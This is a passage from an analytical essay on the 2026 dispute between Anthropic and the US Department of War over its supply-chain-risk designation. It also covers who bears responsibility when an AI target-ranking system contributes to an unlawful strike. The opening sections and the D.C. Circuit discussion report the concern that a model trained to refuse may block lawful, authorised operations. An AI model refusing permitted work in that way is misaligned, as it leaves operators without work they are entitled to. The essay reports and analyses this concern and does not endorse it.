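A refusal trained into the model works differently, because the model may refuse a user's request during an operation even though the developer has no connection to the system.

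The department can look for such refusals when it tests a new model, which it does with prompts that imitate real work. But testing has limits. Suppose the testers try 1,000 realistic prompts and see no wrong refusals. If the model's true rate of wrong refusals is p, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

The test can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a refusal rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, the model would refuse about 30 of 10,000 similar prompts. The number could be higher if real prompts differ from the test prompts, as they might in an emergency. The department's worry about reliability is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every supplier that trains its models to refuse anything.

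### What is known about military use

Public records confirm that the US military has used Claude in operations but give almost no detail. In an order of 8 April 2026, three appeal judges wrote that the Department of War began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations, but that doesn't show that anyone carried them out.

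News reports linked Claude to the US operation in Venezuela in January 2026. The closest thing in the California court's order is an episode the judge calls the "Operation Incident", though the order doesn't identify the operation. In his memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a warfighting system during active operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the department with operational software.

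It also does not explain what troubled the executive. The comment may have been about whether the use was legal or moral, or only about whether Claude could do the job. Michael described no attempt to stop the use and wrote that the existing contract clearly permitted it. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

These accounts support the claim that Claude was part of a system used in an operation, but they don't establish whether it translated documents, summarised intelligence or helped to choose targets. A statement that the military "used Claude" could mean that the model sorted reports for an analyst or that it recommended a strike, which are very different roles.

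Some agencies reportedly kept adopting Anthropic's models after the designation. The court cites April 2026 news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, the company's model with strong cyber abilities.

### The ruling in California

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and on 9 March the company challenged each designation in a separate court. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco heard the challenge to the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Congress passed this law in 2010 to protect national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it.

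On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had taken an open position on contract terms. The government argued that a company hostile enough to criticise it in public might turn to sabotage, but Lin found nothing in the evidence to support that inference. The law also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and to tell Congress which he considered. Hegseth had stated that none was available, but his letters to Congress didn't discuss any.

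She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. In his memorandum, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and virtue-signalling in his announcement, which came the day after Amodei's public statement.

The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this because the department had accepted the limits for two years, and nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Its lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, a risk that would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the clause.

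Anthropic won on due process too, because it had no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them. It lost its claim that the President's order violated the separation of powers. Lin left the department free to choose any supplier.

The government had already conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order forbidding the military's suppliers to do any business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an article from the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department also said that contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. It added that the § 3252 designation would not stop them from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

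### The ruling in Washington

The second case went to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a financial loss to one company against the prospect of a court managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

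At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined him. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, gives the core of the reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from doing certain tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The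 majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that intentions don't matter under this law.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority based that conclusion on reading "otherwise manipulate" in the statute to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, a company that openly trains its model to refuse a task is manipulating the product, as a saboteur would be. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the possible result, "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

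Henderson rejected this reading. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report on an Argentine site, quotes her as writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic fell within the definition, but this is probably a mistake, since it conflicts with her quoted words and her vote.

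| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What makes a supplier a risk | The danger of covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | What the supplier does to the product, whatever its motive |
| Anthropic's restrictions | An open position on contract terms | A possible cause of failure in an operation |
| Freedom of speech | The government retaliated unlawfully | Claim rejected |
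| Notice and a chance to respond | The government violated due process | Claim rejected; any procedural shortfall made no difference |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on free speech. One law refers to an adversary who subverts a system, while the majority read a phrase in the other as broad enough to cover a well-meaning supplier. The Associated Press reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But on free speech, both courts had to judge the same officials' motives over the same few days, and only Lin found retaliation.

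The judges also considered different kinds of limit. Lin focused on the usage policy, which can't make a model stop working, and on the lack of any remote access, while the majority focused on restrictions inside the model, which can make it refuse. The two limits in dispute were contract terms, and deleting them would not have changed Claude's weights. An "all lawful uses" clause therefore wouldn't by itself have solved the problem the majority described. For that, the department would have needed a promise about how Anthropic trained the model.

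The majority's reading is also very broad, because every supplier arranges and controls how its product works. A company that limits what users can do with its accounting software for security reasons has "manipulated" it in this sense. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A defender of the ruling can answer that the secretary still needs evidence of a risk to national security, and that the majority found "ample support" for one here. How much this requirement protects other suppliers depends on how closely later courts examine the evidence.

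### Where the case stands

The Washington ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Lin's earlier decision remained in effect afterward. It went against the other designation, the President's general ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

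Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. It also argued that the secretary skipped the notice the law requires and that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by then.

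### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January applies to every AI supplier, so new contracts with Google, xAI, Microsoft and OpenAI should contain the "any lawful use" wording. This wording conflicts with little in the published policies of Google and xAI, neither of which has a clause on conventional weapons.

OpenAI announced its agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but The Intercept objected that the company had published only fragments of the text. In an internal memorandum that The Information published, Amodei called the agreement's "safety layer" "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken his company's place, which is a reason to treat his verdict with caution. But outsiders can't settle the matter from fragments, because the effect of such a ban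 depends on its exact wording.

The docket in Washington lists a brief supporting Anthropic by employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity. Technology trade associations, former service secretaries and the American Civil Liberties Union also backed Anthropic.

The episode has made it costlier for any supplier to refuse the clause. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about being associated with the company. A smaller company might not survive that. Its managers may accept the clause even if they object to it, so other suppliers' signatures are weak evidence that they considered the limits unnecessary.

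### Whether a clause adds anything to the law

A contract can mention autonomous weapons or surveillance without restricting them any more than the law already does. The invented clauses below show how much the wording affects what a contract forbids.

| Clause | Does it forbid anything lawful? | What happens if the government loosens the rules |
|---|---|---|
| "The customer may use the model for all lawful purposes." | No | The customer may do more |
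| "The customer will not use the model for unlawful surveillance." | No | The customer may do more |
| "The customer will not use the model to direct weapons where its own policy requires human control." | Only what the customer's policy already forbids | The customer may do more |
| "The customer will follow surveillance law as it stands on the date of signing." | Not at first | The old limit still applies |
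| "The customer will not use the model to direct autonomous weapons." | Yes | The ban still applies |

The customer can loosen the third clause without asking the supplier, even though it looks like a firm limit. This matters in the United States because no federal statute bans autonomous weapons outright, and the department can revise its directive, which calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. If the ban in OpenAI's contract is like the last clause, OpenAI got something close to what Anthropic had asked for, but if it is like the third, OpenAI accepted the department's existing policy.

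A clause that only repeats the law still has some value. Citizens often can't sue over secret surveillance because they can't prove that it affected them. A supplier could sue for breach of contract or refuse to provide the next model, but only if it finds out about the breach.

Anthropic's two limits forbid lawful uses, but they leave room for dispute. The department could argue that a search covering everyone in one suburb is too small to be "mass" surveillance. A drone that chooses its own targets in an area a commander has approved might or might not count as autonomous. Contracts usually address such doubts with definitions and examples, but here the drafters would also have to cover weapons and methods that don't exist yet.

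### How a contract could meet both sides' objections

Some of the department's objections concern how a limit works in practice, and better drafting could resolve them. An officer would not have to call the company for an exception if the contract listed emergencies in which the department could act first and report afterwards. The parties could also agree in advance, for instance, that the ban on autonomous warfare does not cover defence against incoming missiles.

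The contract needs a different clause to address the fear of undisclosed guardrails. A developer could promise to list every subject on which it has trained a model to refuse, and to replace any model that refuses too often in the department's tests. The department would then know roughly what it was buying. The developer would lose some freedom to change its training between versions, and it can't promise that a model will never refuse by mistake.

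Anthropic can't see whether the department has breached the limits, and the department would never let a supplier read secret prompts. But an inspector with a security clearance could review the risk scores that Claude Gov already records, read the prompts behind the highest ones, and tell both sides only whether the department had kept to the limits. The scores would need to be suited to detecting breaches, since software that looks for dangerous prompts may not flag thousands of routine requests to match names with addresses. The inspector would also need to be independent of the commanders under review, which is easier to arrange through Congress than through a contract with one supplier.

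## Assigning responsibility for military use

Responsibility for deaths in a strike depends on the law of war, criminal law and the rules on compensation. A contract between a developer and an army doesn't settle it, because a contract binds only the parties that signed it, and the people killed aren't among them. A developer that has released a model's weights may have no contract with the army. The rulings on Anthropic don't settle responsibility either, because they concern procurement.

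### One strike, five parties

A hypothetical case makes these rules easier to compare. A developer publishes an open-weight model. An army's contractor fine-tunes it on old intelligence reports and strike records to rank buildings by how likely they are to be military targets. Another company, the system integrator, connects the model to the army's databases and builds the screen that officers see.

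One morning the system puts a house near the top of the list because fighters used it five months earlier. The screen shows a score of 92 out of 100 but not the date of the evidence. A staff officer approves the strike in under a minute, because the commander wants 40 targets a day. A family has since moved in, and the strike kills nine people.

Civilian deaths don't by themselves make an attack unlawful. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target isn't civilian. If they are in doubt about a house, they must presume it is civilian. In this case, a drone was available to watch the house for an hour, but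 nobody sent it, so the strike was unlawful.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original training and the release | Nothing about this army | That some army would adapt the model |
| Fine-tuner | The added training data and the tests of the result | That the model would rank targets | Mistakes caused by out-of-date records |
| Integrator | The data feed and the screen | That the screen left out dates | That officers would rely on the score |
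| Commander | The pace of strikes and the checks before them | That officers had about a minute for each target | That they would miss mistakes |
| State | The purchase, the legal review and the armed forces | The results of its own tests | A steady number of wrong targets |

The developer could foresee military use only in general terms. It could have read that Chinese researchers reportedly adapted Llama for military use, but it couldn't have predicted this particular army, system or house.

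### The state

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible in law. Under Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and it must pay compensation if they violate the treaty. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts widely treat as a statement of general law, lead to the same result. The state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software or the contractor, because its own officer approved the strike.

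The victims may still receive nothing. The state traditionally owes compensation to the victims' state, which may not ask for it. A country's courts usually can't hear a claim against a foreign state for what its army did in war. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2012, when it ruled that Italy had wrongly allowed its courts to hear claims against Germany over crimes in the Second World War.

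Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also obliges each state party to determine, before it uses a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", whether that use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but its defence department reviews new weapons under its own policy.

It is debatable whether Article 36 covers a program that only ranks targets, since it doesn't fire anything. The better view is that it does when officers routinely act on the ranking, because the program is part of how the army attacks. A state that takes the narrower view would review a missile but not the software used to select its targets.

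A good review would measure how often the system is wrong and how many of its mistakes officers catch. Suppose tests show that 5% of the highly ranked buildings are civilian. At 40 targets a day, the list contains on average

40 × 0.05 = 2 civilian buildings a day.

If the model makes two mistakes a day and officers catch three-quarters of them, one mistaken, and possibly unlawful, strike gets through every two days. If the commander doubles the pace and officers catch only half, two get through each day. A review of the model alone would not reveal this increase, because the model's error rate has not changed.

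The contractor may fine-tune the model every month, and each update can change which buildings it ranks highly. If the state reviews only the first version, it knows little about the version used to select a target. The state could require a short test after each update and a full review after any change in the model's task.

Article 36 binds states, so a company doesn't violate it by selling a system that nobody reviewed. But the state's lawyers can't judge the system unless the company tells them what data it used and how the system fails.

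### The commander

A person commits a war crime only with a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The staff officer believed that fighters were in the house, and a careless mistake like his usually doesn't meet this test. The state can therefore violate the law of war even when nobody commits a war crime.

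Under other rules, some courts and lawyers apply a lower standard that includes recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. That could matter if the officer noticed that the evidence might be old and approved the strike anyway.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, the International Criminal Court can hold a military commander liable if he knew, or should have known, that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Because the doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, it may not cover a commander who ignores warnings about a faulty list, even though the "should have known" standard seems to fit him. A model can't commit a crime, so it doesn't count as a subordinate, and if the staff officer made an honest mistake, there is no crime for which the commander can be held responsible.

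The case against the commander is stronger after several similar strikes. Suppose investigators tell him that aircraft keep being sent to occupied houses because of the list, and he orders his staff to go on approving targets without checks. He now knows about the danger to civilians and can reduce it. A prosecutor could argue that he consciously accepted their deaths, which some courts would treat as enough for a war crime. Even if the prosecution fails, most armies can punish an officer for neglecting his duty. That punishment is also more realistic for the original strike, though the army must be willing to discipline its own people.

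### What a supplier has to know

The standard example of criminal liability for knowing supply is the trial of Bruno Tesch and two colleagues before a British military court in Hamburg in March 1946. *The Zyklon B Case*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of the trial, describes a company with a large, lawful business arranging supplies of Zyklon B, a poison gas, for killing lice and other vermin. A separate manufacturer sent the gas directly to customers, including the SS, which used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz.

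The prosecution accused the three men of supplying the gas "well knowing" how the SS would use it. The Judge Advocate, the court's legal adviser, said the court had to be sure that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose. Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a material that also had legitimate uses was not a war crime. The court convicted Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and sentenced both to death.

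Former employees testified that Tesch had reported or spoken about killing people with the gas. No witness or document directly showed that Weinbacher knew about the killing, so the prosecution relied on his position. He ran the firm for up to 200 days a year and had access to its books, which recorded large deliveries to Auschwitz. A court can therefore convict a manager without direct evidence of what he knew.

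The third defendant, Joachim Drosihn, was the firm's senior gassing technician. The Judge Advocate asked whether he had been able to influence or prevent the deliveries, and advised that if he hadn't, he could not be guilty, whatever he knew. The court acquitted him. The case report doesn't give the court's reasons, so the court may have doubted that he knew about the murders. But the advice has become an important part of the case, and it means that a supplier is guilty only if he had both knowledge and some power over the supply.

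Under these rules, all three companies probably have no criminal liability for the strike on the house, because a supplier can't aid a war crime that nobody committed. But suppose the army starts using the list to kill fighters' families on purpose. If the fine-tuner sees this in the strike records it receives for its monthly update and delivers the next version anyway, its managers are in much the same position as Tesch. The integrator's managers would be too if their maintenance staff reported what the screens showed and the company kept the system running.

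The developer's position is closer to Drosihn's, because it can't take back the weights even if it learns of the killings. It had full control before the release, so a prosecutor would have to show what it knew then. Knowing that some army might one day misuse a model is far weaker than knowing that a particular customer is murdering prisoners.

Tesch's lawyer also argued, when asking for a lighter sentence, that the SS would have achieved its aims without Tesch. Developers similarly argue that a release adds little to what attackers can already download. That can be a good reason to think a release causes little extra harm, but the same argument didn't save Tesch, who knew what his customer was doing.

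Later courts have disagreed about whether knowledge is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia generally required the helper to know that his acts assisted a crime. The Rome Statute requires a person who aids a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A manager who cares only about being paid might meet the first test but not the second. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so it couldn't convict the contracting company.

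### Suing the companies in the United States

Many developers are American, so victims have a reason to sue in American courts. Until recently, foreigners could try to sue companies there under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear certain claims over violations of international law. The US Supreme Court ended almost all such claims on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*.

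The plaintiffs were followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government suppresses. They alleged that Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, had helped the government find and torture them. According to the dissent's summary of their complaint, Cisco promised to tailor a surveillance system to the campaign against Falun Gong, and its engineers in California kept supporting and improving it. No court had tested these allegations at trial.

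The justices held, by six votes to three, that courts can't create new rights to sue under the statute. The majority reasoned that this power belongs to Congress and that such cases always risk interfering in foreign policy. It left in place only claims like those lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century, which concern piracy, ambassadors and safe conducts. Since victims can't sue over the underlying violation, they can't sue a company for aiding it.

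The plaintiffs also relied on the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The US Supreme Court held that this word doesn't cover people who only assist in torture. Eight of the nine justices agreed with that result, two of them for different reasons.

The family in the invented case therefore couldn't use either law against the developer, the fine-tuner or the integrator, even if a company had deliberately built the system for unlawful killings. But the decision doesn't make such help lawful. According to the dissent, Cisco didn't dispute that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting, and the majority wrote that the political branches or "other international actors" might provide redress. American prosecutors can still charge someone who aids a war crime that federal law covers. The US Supreme Court declined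 to consider an old disagreement over whether knowledge is enough for liability or the helper must share the criminal's purpose.

The ruling reduces the financial pressure on suppliers to ask what a foreign army would do with their products. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) describes these suits as costly to defend and sometimes lasting for years, whatever their merits. Few plaintiffs won a final judgment, but many obtained large settlements.

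Ordinary claims for negligence or a defective product remain possible in principle, but a supplier to the US military has strong defences. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned in a crash sued the manufacturer over the escape hatch, which opened outwards and couldn't be pushed open against the water pressure. The Supreme Court ruled that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that only the contractor knew of.

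These conditions fit the integrator fairly well. If the army approved a detailed design for a screen that shows no dates, and the integrator warned that officers might rely on old evidence, the army made the choice and the integrator is probably protected. If the integrator kept quiet about a danger it had found, it loses the defence. Suppliers therefore have a reason to tell the army what can go wrong.

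The fine-tuner has a harder argument to make. The army may have specified how accurately the model should rank targets, but nobody specified the millions of small changes to the weights that made it favour old evidence. A court would have to decide whether a performance requirement counts as a reasonably precise specification. The rule fits the developer of the original model even less well, because the army never approved that model's design. The court in *Boyle* said that when an officer orders standard helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in how the hatch opens, and a downloaded model resembles one of those helicopters.

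Foreign victims face another barrier. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims because they arose from combat. If the army in the invented case is American, the family would probably lose for the same reason before anyone examined the model.

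### What changes in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

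The integrator is the most obvious defendant because it made the finished system. The fine-tuner could be liable for a defective component, or as a manufacturer if it substantially modified a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied it. It can defend itself by showing that the defect was in a part it didn't change, but that wouldn't help here if the model's preference for old evidence came from the fine-tuning data.

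The developer's liability depends on how it released the weights. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would probably qualify, but a company that publishes one to attract paying customers may not, even though the download is free. As under the AI Act, a licence that forbids military use could also disqualify the developer from the exemption. Even if the exemption applies, a company that builds the software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

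The directive has no general exemption for military products, but the family would still have difficulty using it. A court would first have to decide whether European law governs a death on a foreign battlefield, and then what level of safety a bystander is entitled to expect from a system for choosing targets. A state might also refuse to release the evidence that would show whether the model, the screen or the officer was at fault.

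The EU's AI Act, which sets safety rules that apply before any harm occurs, mostly doesn't cover military systems. Article 2(3) excludes an AI system to the extent that anyone, whether a ministry or a private company, supplies or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The member states wanted to keep control of national security, and the law's supporters could point out that the law of war already regulates weapons. But the exclusion still leaves a gap, because the law of war doesn't require suppliers to document their training data or manage risks as the AI Act requires for sensitive civilian uses.

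The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model for everyone in Europe keeps its duties, even if an army later downloads it. If the contractor sells its ranking system to a police force as well as the army, the police version falls under the Act.

The Act calls the party that develops a system or puts it on the market its provider. A company can also take on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The contractor would probably become a provider if it adapted its target-ranking system to help police assess which people are dangerous.

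As a rough test, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and a contractor fine-tunes it on 100 million, the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens, or 50,000 times as many as the contractor used. Fine-tuning can therefore remove a model's refusals or teach it to choose targets while staying far below the threshold. The test makes sense for deciding who must write the technical documentation, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is.

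### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

New international rules could define these duties more clearly, but governments haven't agreed on any. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the countries agreed that a group of government experts should develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

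Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference used "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The news reports emphasise different opponents. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) attributes the weak outcome to Russia's opposition. Yeni Şafak says the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel.

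Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee a month earlier. Because the convention's members decide by consensus, a few large military powers can block what most other countries want. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but those powers would probably not join it.

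Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the hypothetical case, because an officer approved the strike. The treaty would matter only if it also defined how much human control is enough. A one-minute glance at a score would satisfy a rule that requires a person's approval, but not one that requires the person to have the time and information to disagree.

### Whether a learning machine leaves nobody responsible

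Some philosophers think the difficulty isn't only legal. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour to control it. When a machine learns from data, nobody writes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

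Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned of the danger, and they can't control what an independent system later decides. It seems unfair to blame the commander for a choice he didn't make and couldn't foresee. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can't be fought justly unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use these weapons.

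His argument applies only partly to the strike on the house, since an officer approved it. But if officers approve nearly everything on the list, the model's output largely determines what is struck. The officer also can't see why the house scored 92, so he can't judge the reasoning as he could a colleague's.

The best reply is that people can foresee a rate of error without foreseeing each error. Anyone who had read the legal review would have expected a mistaken strike about every two days, even though nobody could have known that the model would select this house. A commander who accepts that rate is responsible for accepting it, just as a gunner is responsible for firing inaccurate shells near a village. The developer and commander controlled how much risk they took, even though, as Matthias and Sparrow rightly say, they lacked control over the individual result.

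This reply works less well for mistakes that no reasonable test would have revealed. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) argue that the crucial issue in such cases is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, rather than who is responsible. Bridges and medicines sometimes cause accidents even though everyone took proper care, and we still allow them. The comparison is imperfect because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas the family in the house gains nothing from the army's system. Fairness to the family would require a much lower risk than the army would find convenient.

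The number of people involved may be a bigger practical problem than the machine's unpredictability. The fine-tuner left old records in the data, the integrator left out the dates, the officer didn't ask about them, and the commander set the pace. Each can say someone else should have caught the mistake. Large organisations had this problem long before machine learning, and they can reduce it by assigning each check to a named person in advance. If the army had made one officer responsible for confirming the age of the evidence, investigators would know where to begin.

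### How much a supplier should answer for

On one simple moral view, the user alone is responsible for what he does with a lawful tool. An army has lawyers, intelligence and authority that its suppliers lack. If every supplier shared the blame, commanders might feel less responsible for their own decisions, and companies might refuse to sell ordinary products such as lorries and accounting software. This view works well when the user understands the tool and the supplier knows nothing special about how he will use it.

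The position is less convincing when the supplier knows more. The integrator knew that its screen hid the date, while the officer may not have known that the date mattered. Tesch's lawyer relied on the lawful uses of Zyklon B, but those uses don't excuse a supplier who knows that a particular customer will use the next delivery to help commit murder.

It is more reasonable for a supplier's duty to grow with how clearly it can foresee the harm and how much it can do to prevent it. The maker of a general-purpose model has a small duty toward each of its thousands of unknown users. The fine-tuner has a much larger duty because it built a system for choosing whom to attack. Most of an open-weight developer's duty falls before release.

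The main objection is that such a duty may encourage suppliers not to monitor their customers. A company that monitors them learns about abuses and then has to act, while a competitor that keeps no records can claim ignorance. Basing the duty on what a company could easily have found out, rather than only on what it knew, reduces this incentive. Courts can sometimes do this indirectly, as the military court may have done when it convicted Weinbacher without direct evidence. But a company can't be expected to investigate every customer in depth, so it should ask more questions when the danger is greater, for example when a customer wants to fine-tune a model on strike records rather than recipes.

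### The same strike with other kinds of access

Suppose the developer had hosted the model instead. The contractor would upload the strike records to the developer's fine-tuning service, and every ranking request would pass through the developer's servers. The developer could then learn what the system is for and refuse the work. If it saw clear evidence of deliberate attacks on civilians and kept the service running, each further day would resemble another of Tesch's deliveries. The contract might forbid the developer from reading the army's requests, but a court could ask why it accepted that condition for a system that chooses targets.

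Hosting would also help investigators. The developer's records could show which version of the model produced the score, what information it received and, if the integrator's software reported it, how long the officer looked at the answer. With an open-weight model, the contractor and the army would hold the same evidence, and both have reasons to keep it private.

A developer whose model is installed in a closed government system knows its customer and may have adapted the model for national security work, so it can foresee military use much more clearly than the publisher of an open-weight model. But the developer has no access to the installed copy, so it makes its main decisions before installation and whenever it supplies a new version. If it learns from a reliable source that the army is using the model to commit war crimes, it can refuse to deliver the next version.

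| | Open weights | Hosted model | Closed installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer knows about the use | Usually nothing | Potentially a great deal | The customer and the general purpose |
| What it can do after a warning | Publish a statement and withhold future models | Stop the service | Withhold updates and new versions |
| Its most important decision | Whether to release | Whether to continue | What to promise, test and disclose before delivery |
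| Who holds the evidence | The contractor and the army | The developer as well | The army |

A closed installation also gives an American developer the best chance of using the defence from *Boyle*, because the government tests the model, may approve detailed requirements and can receive written warnings about the model's limits. If a developer has warned the government that its model isn't reliable enough to choose targets and officers use it for that anyway, the warning counts in the developer's favour and against those who ignored it.

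The state remains responsible for the strike in all three versions, and the commander's duties hardly change. He still has to give his staff enough time and information to reject a bad target. The versions differ most in whether the developer can find out that the staff aren't rejecting bad targets, and whether it can do anything about it.
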